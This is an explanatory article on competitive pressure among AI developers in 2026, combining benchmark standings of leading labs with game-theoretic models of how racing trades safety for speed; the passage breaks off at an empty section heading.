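# Competitive pressure among AI developers to maximise capability and sabotage rivals

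## The contest among AI developers

Competitive pressure among AI developers is the incentive to build more capable systems sooner, run them harder and hold rivals back when several groups are building advanced AI at once. A developer is any company, laboratory or state project that builds and runs such systems. Developers are in a multipolar race when they are close enough that more than one could lead. The pressure matters for safety because testing a system, securing it and finding out why it misbehaves take time, and a less careful rival may overtake a developer that spends that time.

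### Who is competing in December 2026

The leading developers are three American companies: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). A common measure is the Intelligence Index, a score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) computes from nine benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model first, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI and Google close behind. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had drawn level with OpenAI in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

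The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that let anyone download a model and run it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the Beijing company Moonshot overtaking DeepSeek and Xiaomi in open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days, by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached an open model's score. The American and Chinese governments also have a stake in who leads.

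| Developer | Model | Distance from the front | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | First, with 65 points | Artificial Analysis |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 points behind in mid-November | Artificial Analysis |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 points behind in mid-November | Artificial Analysis |
| SpaceXAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 2 points behind in August, on an older version of the index | Artificial Analysis |
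| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | 93 days behind on 3 December | Raschka |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo, open weights | 177 days behind on 3 December | Raschka |

Leads this small do not last. On 27 October Google's best model on the index scored 50, 8 points behind the leader; three weeks later Google had one at 60. The order also depends on the test. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) found OpenAI's model ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics and behind it in programming. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra above Fable 5.2 on its own set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and law. The research group Epoch AI also keeps a composite score, on which Fable 5.2 set a record in November, 5 points above the old one. A few weeks earlier GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5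 had shared the top spot, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the probability that Astra was the more capable of the two at only 72%.

The gap to the open-weight models is wider and just as hard to measure. On 24 October Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. Three days later Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Kimi scored 46 on it and Astra scored 57. The change of version widened the gap between the best open model and the leader from 3 points to 12. *how far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, reports a similar pattern. On private benchmarks the best open models performed like closed models from 8 to 10 months earlier, a larger gap than public benchmarks suggested. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*,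 put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Raschka's estimate of three months is probably the low end.

### Unreleased models

All these scores describe models that outsiders can use, but the companies also have unreleased models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies can benefit greatly from such models before releasing them. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that in the months before Astra's release the model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage", and reports that his team moved some of its plans forward by half a year. If a company keeps its best model to itself for two months longer than a rival does, public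 scores will understate its position relative to that rival by about two months.

Even an evaluator with inside access cannot publish everything it learns. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Competition between developers therefore keeps outsiders from seeing evidence they would need to measure it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

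### Why each developer speeds up

Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally advanced. Each can either race or go slowly enough to leave time for safety work. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and A's comes first in each cell.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by going slowly and 1 by racing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3 by going slowly. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who serve longer sentences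 when both confess than when both keep quiet.

The table so far leaves out the risk of disaster. Let $L$ be the expected loss that both developers suffer if either of them races, and subtract it from every cell with a racer in it. With $L = 2$, A gets 2 by racing against a slow rival and 3 by going slowly too, so mutual slowness becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium as well, because against a racing B, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can bring down a stag only together, so a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing.

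A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks that B will go slowly with probability $q$, A's average payoff is $3q - 2(1-q)$ from going slowly and $2q - (1-q)$ from racing. Going slowly is the better choice when $q$ is above one half. For any value of $L$ the condition is $q > 1/L$, so the more the two fear a disaster, the less they need to trust each other.

Much of the argument about remedies depends on which of these games the developers are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would race even if it knew that B was holding back, so only changing the payoffs would help. In the stag hunt, A would hold back too if it had good evidence that B was doing so.

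However large $L$ is, fear of disaster alone never rules out mutual racing in this table, because A's restraint does not prevent a disaster caused by B's racing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a richer game in which one side's restraint can make a difference. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only the leader determines how far capability is ahead of safety, so it can lower the risk for both by pausing. Firms can race or pace, which means limiting capability growth to the speed of safety research. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium.

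The two economists then let each firm hide its capabilities until it deploys them, as happens with unreleased models. Pacing became harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival can respond, and the longer the delay, the bigger the lead.

### Three kinds of pressure

A developer in a race may want several things, including to raise its own capability and to hold rivals back. The profit formula in Fudenberg and Koh's model separates these two aims. A firm with capability $A_1$, facing a rival with capability $A_2$, earns profit at the rate $e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$, where $\alpha > \beta > 0$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.3, for example, one unit of progress by the firm multiplies its profit by about 1.65, which creates pressure to raise capability. One unit of progress by the rival cuts the firm's profit by about a quarter, which creates pressure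 to hold the rival back.

Firms in that model can respond to a rival's progress only by advancing faster. Real developers have other options, ranging from keeping research secret, as Anthropic did with its redactions, to sabotage, a deliberate act that uses resources to damage a rival's performance and so improve one's own position.

Developers are also under pressure to cut idle time, when their hardware or models could be advancing their work but are not. The formal model counts any speed below the maximum as idle time. The loss from idle time has grown as AI systems take over research work. Liberty reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, a week's halt for safety checks would lose about four times as much labour as it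 did when people worked alone.

A promise can relieve one of these pressures without changing the others. For example, a developer that agrees not to train a larger model can still run its current model continuously, and it still benefits when a rival has a setback.

### From patents to AI

Economists first analysed this kind of rivalry as a race for a patent. Fudenberg and Koh trace this work back to models by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), which relate market structure to the intensity and speed of research. In these models, each firm chooses once how much to invest. Reinganum (1982) let firms commit to a plan that varies over time. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) then modelled firms that watch and respond to one another. These later models examine how firms move early to pre-empt a rival, leapfrog it, or become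 discouraged after falling behind, all of which will be familiar to people who follow AI companies.

Research in those models never endangers the researchers. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman produced the first formal model of an AI race, in which developers give up safety for a better chance of finishing first.

### What an assessor has to establish

The strength of the pressure in a given race depends on the prize, the number of serious competitors, how far ahead any of them are, how hostile they are to one another, how much information they have and how much they fear disaster. Each of these factors changes the developers' payoffs or how they respond to them.

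The prize is the difference between winning and losing, which the table scores as 4 and 0. That gap is too large if the runner-up can still sell a good product, and too small if the first developer to build some system could shut everyone else out. The number of competitors matters because an agreement among three developers fails if a fourth ignores it. The developers in the table are tied, but one with a year's lead could slow down for a month and still be ahead.

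Enmity is how much worse a developer considers a rival's success than its own, and it can cancel the restraining effect of fear. Suppose a developer that races alone always wins, developers moving at the same speed each win half the time, and A suffers an extra loss $E$ whenever B wins. A will then go slowly only if it thinks the probability that B will hold back is above $(1 + E/2)/L$, compared with $1/L$ without enmity. With $L = 2$, this threshold is 50% without enmity and 75% when $E = 1$. Once $E$ reaches 2, even certainty that B will hold back is not enough, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

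Information and fear are partly matters of belief. How far A can trust B depends on what A can see of B's work. $L$ is the danger as A perceives it, which may be very different from the real danger, so two developers facing the same hazard can behave quite differently if one of them does not believe in it.

These questions can't be answered until the assessor decides who the players are. Fudenberg and Koh have profit-seeking firms in mind, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If the players are companies, there are at least three serious competitors, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of one another in November. SpaceXAI is a fourth, judging by its performance in August, and Moonshot is a fifth if a company can be some months behind and still count as a competitor. If the players are states, there are two, and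 the United States leads China by months. Its advantage in hardware is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

If the players are states rather than companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, first and second in the November scores, count as one player, and their rivalry is no longer part of the analysis. Enmity is also probably higher between the US and Chinese governments than between two firms in California. A pact among the three leading American companies could end the race at the front and still look to the US government like a concession to China. Under a pact between the two governments, the companies would still race one another up to whatever limit the governments had set.

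## Calculating how much caution competition removes

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a developer either races or goes slowly, but real developers can also choose how much safety work to skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much they would skip if the first advanced AI were so powerful that only finishing first mattered. Most later models of AI races keep its trade-off between speed and caution and change one or two of its other assumptions.

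### The model

Each of $n$ developers has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\mu$. Each chooses a level of caution $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. A developer's score is $c - s$, and the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works safely.

A developer gets 1 if it wins and its system is safe. It gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the developer gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. At $e = 0$ the developer doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

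The size of $\mu$ determines how much skipping precautions can help a developer get ahead. Dropping every precaution raises a developer's score by 1. If $\mu$ is 2, capabilities are spread over a range twice that wide, so a weak developer often can't catch a strong one even if it takes no precautions. If $\mu$ is close to 0, skipping precautions is almost the only way to get ahead, and in equilibrium nobody takes any.

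### When nobody knows who is ahead

Suppose first that developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Since nothing distinguishes the developers, they all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$.

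Now let one of them lower its caution by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning gives it $s$ on average and losing gives it $(1-e)s$, so each extra chance of winning is worth the difference, $es$. The total gain is $\varepsilon es/\mu$. Against this, the developer might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and in that case its system is now more dangerous by $\varepsilon$. The cost is therefore $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

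$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If the formula gives more than 1, developers choose $s = 1$.

Adding developers makes each one's caution less likely to matter but doesn't change the advantage from skipping a test. With two developers, each expects to win half the time, so half the time its own caution decides whether there is a disaster. With ten, its caution matters one time in ten. When $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, two developers take full precautions, while five choose $s = 0.4$, and the probability of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.5, five developers choose $s = 0.8$ and the probability falls to 20%.

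### When developers know more

In the second case each developer knows its own capability $x$ but not its rivals'. It wins only if all the others are weaker, which has probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. Balancing gain against cost as before gives

$$\frac{e(n-1)\,s(x)}{1 - s'(x)} = x,$$

where $s'(x)$ is the rate at which caution rises with capability. The solution is $s(x) = x/k$, with $k = e(n-1) + 1$, up to the maximum of 1. Strong developers are careful because they will probably win anyway and would have to live with the result. Weak ones gamble. (Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also chose the unsafe option more readily when they lagged.)

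In the third case everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up $\Delta$. If the leader's caution is $s$, the runner-up can overtake only by going just below $s - \Delta$. It would then get about $s - \Delta$, compared with $(1-e)s$ for staying behind. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

$$s - \Delta \le (1-e)s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

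The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up, and sets $s = \Delta/e$, again capped at 1. With $e = 1$, a leader half a unit ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and two developers that know they are level take no precautions.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the developers might have gives the probability of disaster in each case.

| $\mu$ | Enmity $e$ | Developers | No information | Private information | Public information |
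|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher $\mu$. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when developers know nothing about their own or each other's strength. Two developers with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$ are perfectly careful in that case, but once each learns its own strength the risk is 33%, because a developer that knows it is weak takes less care. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard.

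Public information is riskier than private information throughout the table, but this order can reverse. For two developers with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, I used the model's formulas to calculate a risk of 56% under private information and 42% under public information.

The leading developers of 2026 are somewhere between these two cases, because their released models have public scores and their internal models don't. They are also close in capability, which is what creates the danger in the public case.

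### When more competitors make the race safer

The last two rows of the table contain an exception. With private information, $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

A developer cuts corners only if its capability is below $k$, which is 1.5 with two developers and 3 with five. Each developer has a 30% chance of being below $k$ in the smaller race and a 60% chance in the larger one, so individual developers are more reckless in the larger race. But the most capable developer always wins, and it is below $k$ only if all the others are too. The probability of this is $0.3^2$, or 9%, with two developers and $0.6^5$, or about 7.8%, with five.

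When it does happen, the best of five developers is usually nearer the line than the best of two, and so more careful. The average probability of disaster in those cases is $1/(n+1)$, which is one third with two developers and one sixth with five. Multiplying this by the chance of such a case gives an overall probability of disaster of 3.0% with two developers and 1.3% with five.

The exception is narrow. With the same $\mu$ and $e$, the risk is lowest with four developers, then rises to 4.8% with eight and 17% with ten. Each additional developer raises $k$, and once $k$ passes $\mu$, even the strongest possible developer cuts corners. The exception also requires that developers can't see one another's capabilities. Under public information, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 9.7% to 22%, because a larger field is more likely to have a close second. It would be unwise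 to count on this exception for AI, because outside firms score every major release.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score wins with certainty, so the smallest lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They studied two states racing for a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is ahead by $d$, it wins with probability

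$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-md)}.$$

The number $m$ sets how decisive the race is. A developer with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when $m = 1$ and 95% when $m = 6$. In the limit of infinite $m$, the developer with the higher score always wins, as in the original model.

Luck makes the biggest difference to close rivals. For two states that know they are exactly level, balancing gain and cost in the same way gives a caution of $s = 2/(em)$, capped at 1. With $e = 0.9$, each state chooses 0.74 when $m = 3$ and 0.37 when $m = 6$. Without luck, both choose zero. Luck makes them more cautious because skipping a test then improves a state's odds only slightly.

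This partly overturns the result about information. In an example with $\mu = 1.44$ and $e = 0.9$, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier than private information when $m$ is above 6, but safer when $m$ is below 6. As luck becomes more important, evenly matched rivals quickly become more careful if they can see each other, while weak states that can't see their rivals keep taking risks for longer. Complete ignorance is still safest, or tied with private information, but it isn't realistic for a developer that runs its own tests.

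The paper illustrates both effects with historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 started a race in space by showing everyone that the two countries were close. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the researchers chose them as illustrations and each has other explanations.

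They also argue that races become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what was needed, and the work sped up.

The value of $m$ for AI is hard to estimate. Google gained ten points on the Intelligence Index in three weeks, so a lead of a few points looks like poor evidence of who will finish first. That suggests a fairly low $m$, at which openness about capabilities makes the race safer. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. If a better system helps its owner build the next one sooner, small leads will become harder to reverse and $m$ will rise.

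### Unequal enmity

Armstrong and colleagues assumed the same level of enmity between every pair of developers. This assumption does not fit well with a race in which some competitors are companies in the same city and others answer to rival governments.

In the public-information case, the leader limits its caution to stop a rival from overtaking, so the formula uses the rival's enmity, not the leader's. If there are several rivals, the leader has to satisfy the condition $s \le \Delta/e$ for each of them. Suppose that it is 0.2 ahead of a friendly company with enmity 0.2, and 0.4 ahead of a hostile state project with enmity 0.8. The leader could exercise full caution if the company were its only rival, but the state project limits its caution to 0.5 despite being further behind. Measuring only the gap between first and second place can therefore miss the competitor that is causing the pressure.

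Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who modelled a race that unfolds over time and found that a wider gap between two rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In their own paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A state that minds less takes less care, and its rival then takes less care too. They suggest that autocracies mind less than democracies, citing democracies' greater efforts to avoid casualties in war. It is unknown whether this difference carries over to AI.

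The same parameter, enmity ($e$), partly addresses the worry that AI races don't have a single winner. Enmity can be high because two developers are hostile to each other or because the technology gives its owner a great advantage. A company that could come second and still sell a good product has a low $e$, even if its managers hate their competitors.

### When losers can cause disasters too

In the original model, only the winner's caution matters. This assumption is hard to defend for AI, since several developers train and run dangerous systems before anyone has won.

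Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's caution count for a share $\gamma$ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. When the two states know nothing about capabilities, each multiplies its caution by

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)(1-e).$$

With $\mu = 1.44$, $e = 0.9$ and no luck, two states choose a caution of 0.8 if only the winner matters, so the risk is 20%. If both states matter equally ($\gamma = 0.5$), the multiplier is 0.55, so caution falls to 0.44 and the risk rises to 56%.

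Caution has become a public good, because part of the effort a state puts into it now makes its rival's victory safer, which the state hardly values. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a change in the same direction in simulations with public information. The table above is therefore probably too optimistic on this point.

### Races with many rounds

Fudenberg and Koh classify *Racing to the Precipice* as a static model because each developer chooses only once. Developers that choose repeatedly can respond to their rivals' earlier choices, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's own model do.

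*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have been doing well, to model a race over a number of rounds. Safe players take precautions that reduce their payoff each round, and they move at speed 1. Unsafe players skip the precautions and move at a higher speed $v$, but with probability $p$ they suffer a setback and lose everything. A third type plays safe in the first round, then copies its rival's last move.

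If the race is short, the final prize $B$ matters far more than earnings along the way. Han and colleagues average payoffs over the rounds played, so an unsafe player, who finishes sooner, earns $v$ times as much per round. Leaving out a factor common to all payoffs:

- Two safe players get $B/2$ each.
- Two unsafe players get $(1-p)vB/2$ each.
- An unsafe player facing a safe one gets $(1-p)vB$, and the safe one gets nothing.

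Both players do better if both are safe when $p > 1 - 1/v$. With $v = 1.5$, that means a risk above 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.67, however, a player facing a safe rival still gains by being unsafe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.67 it is a stag hunt. Players who copy success favour whichever strategy does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so they settle on safety only when $p > 1 - 1/(3v)$, or 0.78.

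For risks between 0.33 and 0.78, players end up acting unsafely although they would all be better off acting safely. With five teams the upper limit rises to 0.94, because with more teams it is more likely that at least one acts unsafely and takes the prize.

Conditional players, who copy their rivals, make no difference to these limits. In a short race, the unsafe rival is already ahead by the time they react, and stays ahead. Repetition helps only if the race is long enough for earnings along the way to matter more than the final prize. In a long race where players share earnings of 4 per round, safety costs 1 and unsafe players have no chance of being caught, conditional players beat unsafe ones once the risk is above 0.25.

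Han and colleagues also conclude from long races that it may sometimes be right to encourage risk-taking. In the same example, two players earn more if both are unsafe until the risk reaches 0.5, so between 0.25 and 0.5 their caution lowers their own earnings. But "social welfare" here means the players' average payoff, which leaves out everyone else an AI disaster might harm, so I wouldn't base a policy on it.

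The model's treatment of disaster is also weak, because a player can lose no more than its winnings. When the researchers let setbacks hit safe players too, the limits for short races stayed the same. This isn't surprising, since a safe player that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. The simulation also has a population of 100 players copying successful ones, which seems an odd way to describe a handful of companies facing a catastrophe that may happen only once.

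### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a budget between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This agrees with most of the table above, although the model uses budgets instead of scores.

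Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' new finding is that, above a critical market size, firms pursue AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that they do so "because other firms are racing." This can't happen in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the worst outcome, a disaster, is worth 0.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is equally likely to lead to success or disaster. Success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, while disaster is worth $-20$ to every firm. A firm with no rivals can expect $5 - 10 = -5$ from building AGI, so it would not build it. If a rival is going ahead regardless, a firm that stays out can expect $-10$, while one that joins and has an even chance of winning can expect $-10 + 2.5 = -7.5$. The firm therefore joins, although neither firm would have started alone.

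This may explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and keep building. Their behaviour doesn't prove they are sincere, since a firm that wanted to keep out new competitors might do the same.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make the outcome safer when there are fewer firms. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't capture this effect because its developers have no budgets.

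### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Developers in a race neglect safety because they want to beat their rivals and because some of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. The second reason would apply even if nobody cared who came first. Gan (2026) tried to separate the two in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan's model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats the best human experts in every field. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that is best for the three labs together, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 4.1%. If Gan removes the contest first, over 90% of the gap between those probabilities disappears. The contest's share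 of the gap is smaller if he removes it second, and averages 65% over both orders. When the starting probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the average share is 44%.

The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that speed. The model therefore doesn't predict how fast labs will race, but it does give a reason to think that, if labs would go that fast, rivalry accounts for a large part of their speed.

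Gan's results on the number of labs are close to the older ones. More labs make each lab race harder, provided the total hazard at a given pace stays the same. If each lab adds a hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Gan's result on openness and *Racing to the Precipice* seem to contradict each other because they deal with different kinds of openness. In the older model, developers learn how strong their rivals are, and the strong keep their advantage. In Gan's, if every lab published its capability research at once, none could get ahead or gain by hurrying, so all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. A benchmark score reveals a lab's strength to its rivals but not its research. Gan concedes that real publication comes late and leaves things out, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

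### Does caution always cost speed?

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages". Its example is a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less careful competitor.

Some safety work surely helps developers commercially, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Suppose that caution up to a level $f$ doesn't slow development at all. In the no-information case, developers would choose the larger of $f$ and $\mu/(en)$. Five developers with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$ would have chosen 0.4 anyway, so the risk stays at 60% if $f$ is 0.3 and falls only if $f$ is above 0.4. Finding safety measures that don't slow development is useful, but in this model they reduce risk only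 when they go beyond what developers would have done under pressure.

Going first may also be a disadvantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. If the first firm on the market gains a large advantage, competition leads to premature release, and this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. But firms can also learn from their rivals' accidents, so each may wait for another to go first, in which case competition delays deployment. Such waiting is more plausible for a product whose faults show up in use and can be fixed than for a system whose first serious failure would harm everyone, including the firms that waited.

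## Judging whether a developer would slow down

A developer may also hold back because winning isn't worth the extra danger. The simplest way to judge this is a static test, which treats the race as a single decision and compares the developer's prospects if it races and if it goes slowly.

### Does racing pay?

As before, let a safe win be worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's safe win $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. A developer wins with probability $p$, its own system is safe with probability $s$, and its rival's is safe with probability $t$. Its expected payoff is

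$$ps + (1-p)(1-e)t.$$

Racing raises $p$ and lowers $s$, so it can raise or lower the total. Suppose a developer is slightly behind and has a 40% chance of winning if both sides go at the same pace. Its chance rises to 55% if it races alone and falls to 25% if only its rival races. Its own system has a 90% chance of being safe if it goes slowly and a 70% chance if it races. The corresponding chances for its rival's system are 80% and 60%. These invented numbers give the developer the following payoffs.

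| | $e = 0.5$, rival slow | $e = 0.5$, rival races | $e = 1$, rival slow | $e = 1$, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goes slowly** | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.225 |
| **Races** | 0.565 | 0.46 | 0.385 | 0.28 |

At the highest enmity, racing gives a developer a higher payoff than going slowly, whatever the rival does. At an enmity of $e = 0.5$, racing against a slow rival lowers the developer's payoff, because it raises the chance of disaster from 16% to 25.5%.

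*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that although AI developers are plainly racing, going fast may not serve even their selfish interests. The title refers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses inside before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. People use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if racing is the best selfish move, and the fact that many people are racing doesn't establish that.

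The usual reply is that rivals will build the technology anyway. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) sets out this argument and disputes it. The reply has some force because, in the table, even the moderately hostile developer does slightly better by racing once the rival races, whether or not the rival is making a mistake.

The reply is much weaker if the rival hasn't yet decided whether to race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the developer's racing provokes its rival, the developer's payoff drops from 0.60 to 0.46 at moderate enmity and from 0.36 to 0.28 at the highest, so even a developer that hates its rival would be worse off for having started.

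In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a race between states for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. They call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if those assumptions hold, a race is also likely to end in war between great powers, loss of control over the AI or damage to liberal democracy.

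However, both sides can lose from a race in a prisoner's dilemma too, so the argument also requires that each state would prefer to hold back when its rival does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head two leading developers, say they have this preference. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both as favouring a pause if every rival joined, though a company gives up nothing by saying so.

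### Trading away a little caution

Developers can also give up caution in small steps. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, derives a test for this. A small shift of effort from safety to speed pays only if

$$\frac{\text{relative fall in } s}{\text{relative rise in } p} < 1 - \frac{(1-e)t}{s}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of value the developer loses if its rival wins instead. In the example with $e = 0.5$ and both sides going slowly, this share is about 0.56. A change that raises the developer's chance of winning by a tenth, from 40% to 44%, therefore benefits the developer only if it lowers the safety of its system by less than about 5.6%, from 0.9 to no lower than about 0.85.

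The rival's caution matters as well as its speed, because a more careful rival has a higher $t$, which makes losing to it less bad. If $(1-e)t$ exceeds $s$, the developer would prefer its rival to win and should move effort from speed to safety.

A reckless rival has the opposite effect, even on a developer that doesn't care who wins. Suppose such a developer can gradually give up caution until it is as fast and as unsafe as its rival, at which point each has an even chance of winning. It should give up some caution only if its chance of winning starts below 25%, and should stop when the chance reaches 25%. (The post originally gave a different condition, which a reader corrected and the author accepted.)

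For example, say the developer starts with a 10% chance of winning, and its system has an 80% chance of being safe, compared with 20% for the rival's. If the developer cuts its safety to 57.5%, its chance of winning rises to 25% and the overall chance of a safe outcome rises from 26% to 29%. Any further cut would lower the overall chance. Concern about a careless rival can therefore justify some haste, but in this example it doesn't justify cutting safety to the rival's level.

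The same test applies to a developer with no rivals. The developer can treat the world without advanced AI as a rival that is always safe and wins if the developer fails. If people are likely to be wiser and better prepared later, waiting may be worth more than success now, in which case the developer should do only safety research.

A commenter on the post objected that most of the pressure comes from the money and power that developers gain with each slightly stronger system, over hundreds of rounds. A test with one prize at the end omits these gains. The test also treats the rival's choice as fixed, although much depends on how the rival would respond.

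### When fear of disaster drops out

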